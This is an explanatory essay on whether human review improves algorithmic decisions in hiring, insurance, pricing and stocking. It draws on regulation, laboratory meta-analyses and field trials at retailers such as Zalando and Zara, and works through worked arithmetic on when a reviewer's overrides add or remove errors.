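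Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or consumer credit. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The employer has to choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Baum and Laux argue that this may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a prepared person who can intervene is more useful than a required click. The difference is smaller in practice, since regulators already interpret Article 22 as requiring more than a click. McClune complains that nobody explains how to comply, and Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch.

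Companies now have more time to work it out. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that amendments to the AI rules were adopted on 29 June 2026. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

American states have written narrower rules. As Knight describes it, Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review individually each claim or treatment that a health insurer wants to refuse as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The word "individually" seems to rule out approving refusals in batches. It is much harder to prove that the director's judgement was independent, because a director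 who reads the software's answer first and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who thought the case through. The rule sensibly covers only refusals, since wrongful refusals are the mistakes that harm patients most directly and the limit keeps the number of reviews down.

California's privacy regulator has written a more general definition of human involvement. Its requirements for automated decisions apply from January 2027 and cover significant decisions about people, including hiring and dismissal, where technology replaces or largely replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can check her knowledge and authority before she reviews any cases, but it can check her analysis only by looking at how she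 works.

### Tests for a review step

A reader who wants to know whether a review at work is real could try the following.

1. Find out what happens to a case if the reviewer does nothing. If it goes ahead, nobody needs her approval, whatever the procedure manual calls it.
2. Divide her working time by the number of cases, and compare the answer with how long a colleague takes to read one file properly.
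3. List what she can see or find out that the software didn't give her.
4. Ask about the last recommendation she overturned. Did her decision stand, and did it cause her any trouble?
5. Give another qualified person a random sample of approved cases without showing the software's answers. Some disagreement is normal between any two people, so look for plain mistakes that the reviewer let through.
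6. Pick a decision from six months ago and try to reconstruct the facts and rules that applied on the day.
7. Ask who would have to answer for a bad decision, and whether that person could have changed it.

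## When a human check improves a decision

A reviewer may have the time, information and authority to disagree with a system and still make its decisions worse, because anyone who can correct its errors can also spoil its right answers. Suppose the system gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and spoils a share f of the right answers. Her work lowers the error rate only if she removes more errors than she adds:

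e·d > (1 − e)·f.

The table shows the effect of one reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The table's figures are shares of all cases.

| System's error rate | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 1% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

She performs equally well in every row, but she does more harm than good once the software errs in fewer than about 5.7% of cases. Rearranging the inequality gives d/f > (1 − e)/e. When the system errs in 10% of cases, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 2% she has to be more than 49 times as likely, and at 1%, more than 99 times. Her actual ratio is about 17. The expert who found too many broken-leg exceptions overturned 13% of the formula's errors and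 3.3% of its right answers. Her ratio was about four, and she needed more than nine.

As with the broken legs, unequal costs can change whether a check is worthwhile. Say an accounts department's software approves 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are fakes. A reviewer with the same d and f stops ten of the fakes and wrongly holds up 29 real invoices. Judged by error count alone, she makes the results worse, because errors rise from 20 to 39. But if paying a fake loses £5,000 and holding up a real invoice costs £50 in phone calls, she saves £50,000 for £1,450 plus her wages.

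### What happens on average

Many experimenters have measured how well people do alone, how well a system does alone, and how well people do with its help. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the system's output and made the final decision. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed each one as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

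People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19 on average, although there were too few of these results to rule out zero. Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more than the type of task. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

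Two tasks from the same research team illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures give minimum values for d and f. With the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, it rose from 27% to 31%, so they must have changed at least four of every 73 right answers to wrong ones, or 5.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, staff review is probably least helpful when a company has introduced a system because it outperforms the staff.

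Most of that AI predates today's language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

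AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI, from another developer, checked another 30 at each stage and found no errors in the extracted figures, though it might make the same mistakes as the first. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits a suggestion from 2024, when only three experiments had tried a fixed division of the work.

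These averages don't show how well a reviewer could do with information the software lacks. In both tasks in the table, people and software judged the same text or photograph, so nobody had extra information like the account manager's knowledge of the roadworks.

### Large errors and smooth answers

Review can't help much if people miss the errors that matter most. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and summarise their experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates that matched the model's almost exactly, so only the label differed.

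When students could not adjust the model's estimates, 66% chose to use the model. Allowing adjustments raised that share by seven percentage points and made students more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments lowered accuracy. They also adjusted the model's estimates less often than nearly identical human ones. The content of the advice can't explain this difference, so it is a fairly clear case of automation bias.

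More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust it, they changed it by less. An employer who keeps a reviewer to catch large errors hopes for the opposite. However, a short profile gave the students little information for detecting a bad estimate. Letting staff adjust a good model's estimates could still raise overall accuracy if it led more of them to use the model instead of ignoring it.

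*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

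Those two accuracy figures appear to refer to the first and last stages. If so, the physicians were less accurate in the first stage than an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must have changed at least one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so their accuracy equals d, about 58%. If they also caught 58% of its errors in the first stage, they must have changed about 16% of its right answers to wrong ones. By this rough estimate, their check would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than 22% of the time.

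The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Neely doubts that a claims assessor approving an agent's work fifty times a day would do better than doctors who knew they were in an experiment. He may be right, but an assessor can sometimes ring the customer, an option that a physician with a recording of a heartbeat doesn't have.

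A polished answer makes errors harder to see. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also set a business problem they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a short training session |
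|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The least accurate group gave the most coherent answers, and took about 30% less time than the consultants without AI. A manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred the least accurate ones. The training may have reduced accuracy, though the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is small enough to be chance. Current models might well solve that particular problem. But the consultants couldn't tell which tasks were beyond the model's abilities, and a stronger model can do more tasks without making it clear which ones it still can't do.

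Better AI may also make people less careful. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters judged 44 applicants' mathematical ability. According to a description quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This means d fell as e fell, so a calculation that holds d fixed would have overestimated the quality of decisions made with the better AI.

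### Stronger models and the same grades

If people rely too much on AI, their results should at least get better as the AI does. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this by randomly assigning more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Their tasks included revising a financial report and evaluating a vendor's contract. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7.

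Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, concludes from this experiment that reviewers often edit a strong model's work back towards the human average. The results partly support this. On tasks that needed no outside tools, participants averaged 3.52 unaided and about 4.35 with AI, whichever model they had. When Merali had the models do these tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People working with AI therefore did better than the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but much worse than the strongest.

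But Fuqua imagines a reviewer marking up a finished draft, whereas the participants did a task with a chatbot to help them. A participant who asked the chatbot a few questions and then wrote her own report never had a top-scoring draft to make worse. Merali himself writes that participants "actively degrade" the strongest models' work, but a comparison of average grades can't show whether they rewrote good answers or never asked for them.

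The result is more puzzling because a grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay from $15 to $30, and submitting the best models' answers unchanged would probably have earned that bonus. Participants may not have been able to tell how good the answers were. They may also have been wary of submitting a model's text unedited, because work that looked like a bot's typically got a grade of 0 or 1 and no pay.

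Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8% but did not improve the quality of their work. Merali gave participants only a text chatbot and set tasks of 20 to 60 minutes, and his quality comparison excludes tasks that required several tools. The result is therefore best read as a warning about professionals who use a chatbot for short analyses. A firm that does such work could check whether the warning applies by grading the model's unedited answers alongside its staff's.

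### Weighing private information

The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer has private information, meaning a relevant fact that the system lacks, but she still has to give that fact the right weight. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that people tend towards "naive advice weighting", in which they average their own estimate with the algorithm's using the same weights whether or not they know something useful about the case.

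In an invented example, an insurer's software estimates that each of ten kitchens will cost £4,000 to repair after a leak. It is right about nine. The tenth has a rotted floor and will cost £10,000. The adjuster has seen the rot, but the software has no record of it. The adjuster estimates the tenth kitchen correctly but habitually guesses £5,000 for an ordinary one.

| What she submits | Error on each ordinary kitchen | Error on the rotten floor | Total error |
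|---|---|---|---|
| The software's estimate | £0 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Her own estimate | £1,000 | £0 | £9,000 |
| The average of the two, every time | £500 | £3,000 | £7,500 |
| Her own only for the rotten floor | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Her knowledge is worth £6,000, but she loses more than that by always averaging her estimate with the software's. This moves her too far from the software's estimate when she has no special knowledge, and not far enough when she does. An employer who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that she had no useful information.

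A second mistake is to count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and combines it imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. In this model, the value of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on a scan is four times as common among them as among healthy people. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 31%. If software then flags the scan because of the same shadow, she has learned nothing new. If she treats the flag as independent evidence of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by four again and puts the chance at 64%.

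*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied the information radiologists saw. Giving them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. An early abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), says the AI's predictions didn't help because radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own information and ignored the overlap between the two.

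This supports half of the informational argument for keeping people. The AI lacked valuable context that the radiologists could use. But they had trouble combining that context with a prediction, which is what a reviewer has to do.

### Recommendations built around the reviewer

If people combine advice badly, designers can change the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, ran an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each player decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants, some good and some bad. The player knew which job each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, compared with 60% for sales and 40% for communications. Either piece of information alone, used sensibly, led to the right decision 76% of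 the time.

An ordinary predictive system recommends whatever is most often right for each type. At least half of the type E applicants were good, so it recommended hiring them. But players already knew to hire engineers, and fewer than half of the other type E applicants were good. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore built a "complementary" version that based its advice only on the other applicants and recommended against hiring type E. They relied on players to overrule it whenever a type E applicant was an engineer.

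In the two "triage" versions, the software made no recommendation for types B and C, which left those decisions to the player.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Triage | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

With the predictive version, players did no better than the software alone. With the other three, they beat both the software and unaided people. This is complementarity, which the pooled experiments did not show on average. If players had followed the advice blindly, the complementary version would have been no more accurate than the predictive one. McLaughlin and Spiess had in effect allowed errors where d was close to 100% and used the advice to help players where they were unsure. The bank that trains its fraud model on what its analysts miss applies the same principle.

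Players could still have done much better. A perfectly rational player with the complementary triage version would have made only one mistake in 25. Real players did slightly better with the plain complementary version than with the triage version, possibly because it was simpler to understand, though the difference could be chance.

The game made the designers' task easier than it would be in most companies. They knew exactly what players knew, the players' information was always accurate, and everyone had a chart showing how jobs and personality types related to ability. A company rarely has a list of what its reviewers know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that it can learn from the mistakes people make unaided, on the assumption that people are more willing to take advice on cases they find hard. That requires a record of decisions made before the software was introduced, which many companies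 will not have kept.

### Sending people the right cases

A simpler approach is to choose which cases people see. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. It makes 800 of them with high confidence and gets 16 of those wrong. It makes the other 200 with low confidence and gets 84 wrong. The reviewer again corrects half of the errors and changes 3% of the right answers to wrong ones.

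| Cases she reviews | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Only the 200 unsure ones | 42 | 3 | 61 |

Reviewing every case takes five times as much work and leaves 16 more errors, because among the 800 confident cases she corrects eight errors but changes about 24 right answers to wrong ones.

Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that a similar policy worked best in fact-checking. It automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. In the radiologists' study, too, the best solution was to assign each case to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI, unless radiologists could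 learn to combine the evidence better.

Routing works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUC, where 0.5 means that confidence is no guide at all and 1 means that every right answer carries more confidence than every wrong one. An increase of 0.1 in AUC went with an extra gain of about two percentage points over the better of person and AI alone. This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people an AI's confidence made no difference on average, since a confidence figure is no use to them if it doesn't track accuracy.

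This kind of routing would work poorly with language models that are confident whether or not they are right. It would also fail if a system broke down without becoming less confident, as in the heart-sound trial, where a reviewer who saw only the doubtful cases might have seen very few. That is another reason for reviewers to read a random sample of the confident cases. They should report errors in the system as well as correcting individual cases.

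### Telling reviewers how cases turned out

People can hardly learn when to trust a system if nobody tells them when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

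Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30), though the confidence interval includes zero. With explanations but without feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never find out the outcome cannot learn which explanations to distrust. However, none of the experimenters varied feedback within a study, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

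Feedback is slow or missing in most offices. A bank finds out within days whether a blocked payment was genuine, because the customer complains, but a lender may wait years for a default and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The insurer could still give its claims reviewer useful feedback by having a second person decide a few of her cases from scratch and showing her where their decisions differed.

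People's habits also change with practice. They may grow complacent or tire of false alarms, or they may learn where the system is weak. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. The pooled averages therefore mostly describe people who are new to a system, and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about those who have used one for a year.

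### Answering before the system does

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It should help because reviewers have to read the evidence themselves and can then compare a wrong recommendation with their own view.

In the heart-sound trial, according to Neely, physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw the answer first. In the final stage, when every AI answer was wrong, those who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The whole trial had 48 physicians, so that gap could easily be chance. But an independent view should have helped most in the final stage, so even finding no difference there would count against having physicians form a view first.

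Forming a view first might help less than expected, partly because it makes people more independent of the system. They reject more of its right answers (f) as well as more of its wrong ones (d), so they gain only if their first impressions are good. Agarwal and Moehring found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Asking such people to commit to a view early could make the problem worse.

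Recording a judgement before seeing the system's output probably works best for people who have information the system lacks. An adjuster who writes down "rotten floor" before opening the software's estimate is less likely to underweight that fact. For a reviewer who has only the system's own data, this step mostly adds time.

A reviewer's written first answer is useful to the employer even if it doesn't improve the decision. Once the outcome is known, the employer can compare it with her first answer, the system's answer and her final answer. If she often drops a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation, she needs more confidence or more protection. If she often keeps a wrong answer when the system is right, the employer should probably send her fewer cases.

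## Managers' overrides in pricing, stocking and forecasting

In most of the laboratory experiments, people had no information that the software lacked. But a manager may have spoken to a supplier last week or noticed a fashion before it reached the sales figures. If such knowledge is a good reason to keep people involved, managers' overrides should increase profits. Several companies have let researchers test this by implementing a random selection of managers' overrides, ignoring the rest and comparing the profits.

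### Zalando's discounts

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, managers are on the loop, because the software's price takes effect unless somebody changes it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) contrasts this with hotels where software only recommends room prices to a manager. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes Zalando's system and two experiments on it. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

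Every week, a forecasting model at Zalando predicts how many units of each product will sell in each country at 15 different discounts. A second program uses these forecasts to choose the discounts, between 0% and 70%, that should bring in the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Because the forecasts can be badly wrong, Zalando limits how much the program can change a price in one week.

Category managers, who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, see these prices and can propose bigger discounts. They can't raise prices and must propose the same discount for every country, whereas the software sets a separate one for each. Pricing managers then approve the proposals for their own country in batches that can include thousands of products. They check that the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets, but they don't look at individual prices.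 Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

These managers know their part of the fashion business well, and news about trends is hard to turn into data. But some told the researchers they distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it worked, and a single discount for every country ignores differences in local demand.

Huelden and colleagues first tested the half of all overrides that they expected to do worst, to limit the risk to the business. In a 15-day trial covering 32,897 products in 12 countries, they blocked the managers' discounts for randomly chosen groups of similar products without telling the category managers. Blocking the discounts raised prices by about 30% and cut sales by 65%, but raised profit on those products by 237%.

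In the larger trial, which covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, every override in the randomly chosen groups was blocked. Blocking them had no significant effect on profit across the whole range. The table shows the effect on the products that managers had wanted to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Prices | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller trial: half predicted to be worst | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
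| Larger trial: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (may be chance) |
| Larger trial: half predicted to be worst | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (may be chance) |
| Larger trial: half predicted to be best | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

So the better half of the managers' overrides made money for Zalando, and blocking them lost money. The evidence that the worse half lost money is less consistent than the headline figure suggests. Blocking overrides from the bottom half of the ranking produced a gain of 237% in one trial but only 11% in the other, larger one. Huelden and colleagues point out that the larger trial's estimate is imprecise because it included few such products. Even so, its margin of error runs from about −9% to 30%, well below 237%.

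Part of the explanation may be how the researchers calculated the percentage. They divided the gain by the size of the profit or loss that the products would otherwise have made. A change from a €100 loss to a €137 profit therefore counts as a 237% gain, as does a change from a €100 profit to a €337 profit. When the researchers split the products in the smaller trial into two groups, one group would otherwise have made a loss. The 237% isn't a reliable estimate of what another company would save by blocking its managers' worst overrides.

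Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Category managers said they sometimes cut prices because a trend had failed and too much stock was left. If blocking their discounts cuts sales by 65%, the unsold stock stays in the warehouse, and Zalando may have to sell it for less at the end of the season. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether this happened.

### How Zalando could tell good overrides from bad

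Before the trials, the researchers used the company's existing forecasts to rank the overrides. For each product, they compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the software's price. The following example is invented and simplified.

| | Coat | Dress |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the retailer | €50 | €40 |
| Software's price and forecast sales | €100, 20 sold | €90, 10 sold |
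| Profit predicted at that price | €1,000 | €500 |
| Manager's price and forecast sales | €70, 45 sold | €70, 25 sold |
| Profit predicted at that price | €900 | €750 |

The retailer would block the manager's discount on the coat and accept her discount on the dress. But if the forecast already showed that €70 was the better price for the dress, the software should have chosen it. In this example it couldn't, because a cut to €70 would have exceeded the limit on how far a price may fall in one week.

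Huelden and colleagues think the good overrides worked roughly as follows. The limits exist because a forecast is least reliable far from the usual price. When an expert independently wants the same big discount that the forecast favours, the company has two reasons to believe in it and can safely go past the limit. This account is plausible, but it isn't quite the informational argument, because the ranking doesn't use anything that only the manager knows. Perhaps the limits are too tight, in which case Zalando could get much of the same benefit by loosening them wherever the forecast is favourable. To find out, it would need a trial in which the software could exceed its limits for some products without a manager's agreement.

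The ranking can also lead the company to block good overrides. If a category manager hears that a coat is about to go out of fashion before the forecast reflects it, her discount will look like a mistake and the company will block it. This is another broken-leg case. The company could find out how often it blocks good overrides by letting through a small random sample of those the ranking would block and recording how they turn out.

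### New parts and old parts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a trial at an American retailer of car parts, gives more direct evidence that managers have knowledge that the software lacks. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), stocking car parts is difficult because one model of car has about 30,000 parts, few of which fit other models, and a customer whose car won't start goes to another shop if the part isn't in stock.

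The retailer's software used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to forecast demand in each store, and it flagged parts that weren't worth their shelf space. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its suggestions and kept the parts. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

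Stores that followed the buyers' overrides made 5.77% less profit. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on parts in their growth stage, meaning those fairly new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining parts, which made up the great majority of the range.

Private information should matter most for new products, because a forecast based on past sales has few sales to draw on, and manufacturers already know how the parts are performing. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore know which parts are failing years before the retailer sells many of them. Buyers told the researchers that they often exchanged information with suppliers in conversation. For a ten-year-old part, the sales history already contains most of what a supplier could tell them.

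This explanation came from interviews after the results were known, and the trial didn't record which overrides followed a conversation with a supplier. Later research supports it, though. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports a study, sponsored by the accountants' institute CIMA, of how managers at a car-parts retailer changed software's recommendations about which parts to stock in which stores. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for one that was five years old, and about 6% higher where demand was volatile. In such cases, the managers' changes tended to improve the decision.

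The managers' overall record was poor. In the one product category the researchers studied, managers overrode the software in 48% of decisions. The override was probably a mistake in 38% of decisions and useful in only about 10%. In about another 10%, managers left the software's choice alone when they could probably have improved on it. This means they corrected about half of the software's mistakes but also overrode nearly half of its right answers, so they hardly distinguished between the two. These figures are less certain than those from a trial, because parts that were never stocked have no sales record and the researchers had to estimate whether they would have sold.

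Some of the bad overrides had nothing to do with information. Some of the retailer's stores were independent, and according to the managers, their owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for the company's own stores but 37% of the time for the independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. The managers may have understood their customers very well, but their decisions served the store owners' wishes more than the accuracy of the stocking plan.

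### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

If buyers know about new parts but make poor stocking decisions, the retailer can ask them for what they know and leave the stocking decisions to the software. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later trial at a spare-parts chain, where buyers could change the demand forecast but not the stocking decision that the software based on it. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

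The two trials suggest, but do not establish, that people should adjust a system's inputs rather than its outputs. Grove and Meehl made a similar suggestion when they proposed feeding clinicians' observations into a formula. Nobody has tested both kinds of override side by side. The two trials took place at different times and compared different tasks, so the change from a loss to a gain may have other causes.

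The adjustments have to satisfy a condition that applies to anyone who changes a forecast. Let ε be the forecast's error (the forecast minus actual demand) and let η be the amount that a buyer adds to the forecast. Her new error is ε + η. Its square is smaller than the old one if

η² + 2εη < 0,

which means that she has to move the forecast in the right direction and by less than twice the error. Suppose the software predicts 100 sales and customers will buy 120. Any new figure between 100 and 140 is an improvement. If she is right that sales will be higher but goes up to 150, she has made the forecast worse.

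The same reasoning applies to thousands of forecasts at once. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues separate the variation that the buyers introduced from the error they removed. By themselves, the buyers' changes would have added 2,361 to the variance of the errors, which measures how widely the errors are spread. But the changes tended to offset the software's errors, which removed 4,130, so the variance fell by 1,768. If the changes had offset the errors only half as well, they would have removed 2,065, and the forecasts would have got worse. The buyers would still have known something that the software didn't, but too little to make up for their own inconsistency.

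Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from new products, which made up only 521 of the 17,476 in the trial. The average squared error fell from 6.0 to 2.4 on the researchers' scale for new products and hardly changed for established ones. The fifth of products that brought in the most gross margin accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, while the adjustments lost money on some less profitable products. Yet the buyers changed the forecasts of about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. They could probably have achieved most of the benefit by reviewing a small part of the list.

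### Small tweaks and large corrections

Companies that make or distribute goods have adjusted forecasts by hand for decades. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in which planners could change a statistical prediction of demand. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

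*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article for practitioners, reports that planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of their forecasts. A pharmaceutical company held 17 meetings a month to review its forecasts, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Some changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspected planners of making them to show that they were doing their job. Planners also found explanations for random movements in sales, which made them confident that they could predict the next one.

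Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only when they have reliable information, about a promotion for example, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. By the arithmetic above, a small change in the right direction rarely reduces accuracy, so most of the small changes that did reduce it must have been in the wrong direction. More than a third of all upward changes at the three companies were in the wrong direction. The researchers attribute these mistakes to optimism, which planners may have picked up from their colleagues in sales and marketing.

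At these companies, all the changes combined reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the planners had made only the downward changes, they would have reduced it by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend banning upward changes, since sales sometimes rise for reasons the statistics miss. They advise planners to record a reason for every change and to review the large errors. In their survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

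Planners at the fourth company, a national retailer, were estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock, but they called the result a forecast. When they raised a prediction of likely sales to that level, the average error went from 32% to 65%. If sales will probably be 500, then 550 is a poor forecast but a sensible amount to stock if running out is expensive. The researchers still criticised the practice, because nobody had worked out how much extra stock was worth holding and other managers could easily misread the figures. But anyone who scores managers' overrides should first find out what the managers were trying to estimate.

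More recent data are less encouraging about planners' use of private information. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. The researchers found weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the software lacked, and thought they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for the planners' usual biases improved the adjusted forecasts, so a company with records of past adjustments can improve its adjusted forecasts without asking its planners to change how they work.

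### Zara's old rule of thumb

Managers may also override software because they are used to deciding in another way. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines this at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, which in 2008 introduced software that recommended clearance prices. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then extended the system to other countries and let each country's manager make the final decision. The company expected managers to follow the recommendations because their bonuses depended on revenue.

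In the winter sales of 2010, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the shops accepted the software's recommended price 61% of the time, and managers at franchise companies accepted it 46.4% of the time. When managers departed from the recommendation, they usually set a lower price, often cutting a price that the software had recommended leaving unchanged.

Before 2008, managers divided a product's remaining stock by its current rate of sale to see when it would run out. If that date fell after the end of the sale, they cut the price. They also cut prices to merge two price groups into one, which left them fewer prices to set. The first rule clears the shelves, but it doesn't always bring in the most money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and could sell 70 at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000, so the shop should finish the sale with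 30 unsold coats, which a manager who sees them on the rail may find hard to accept.

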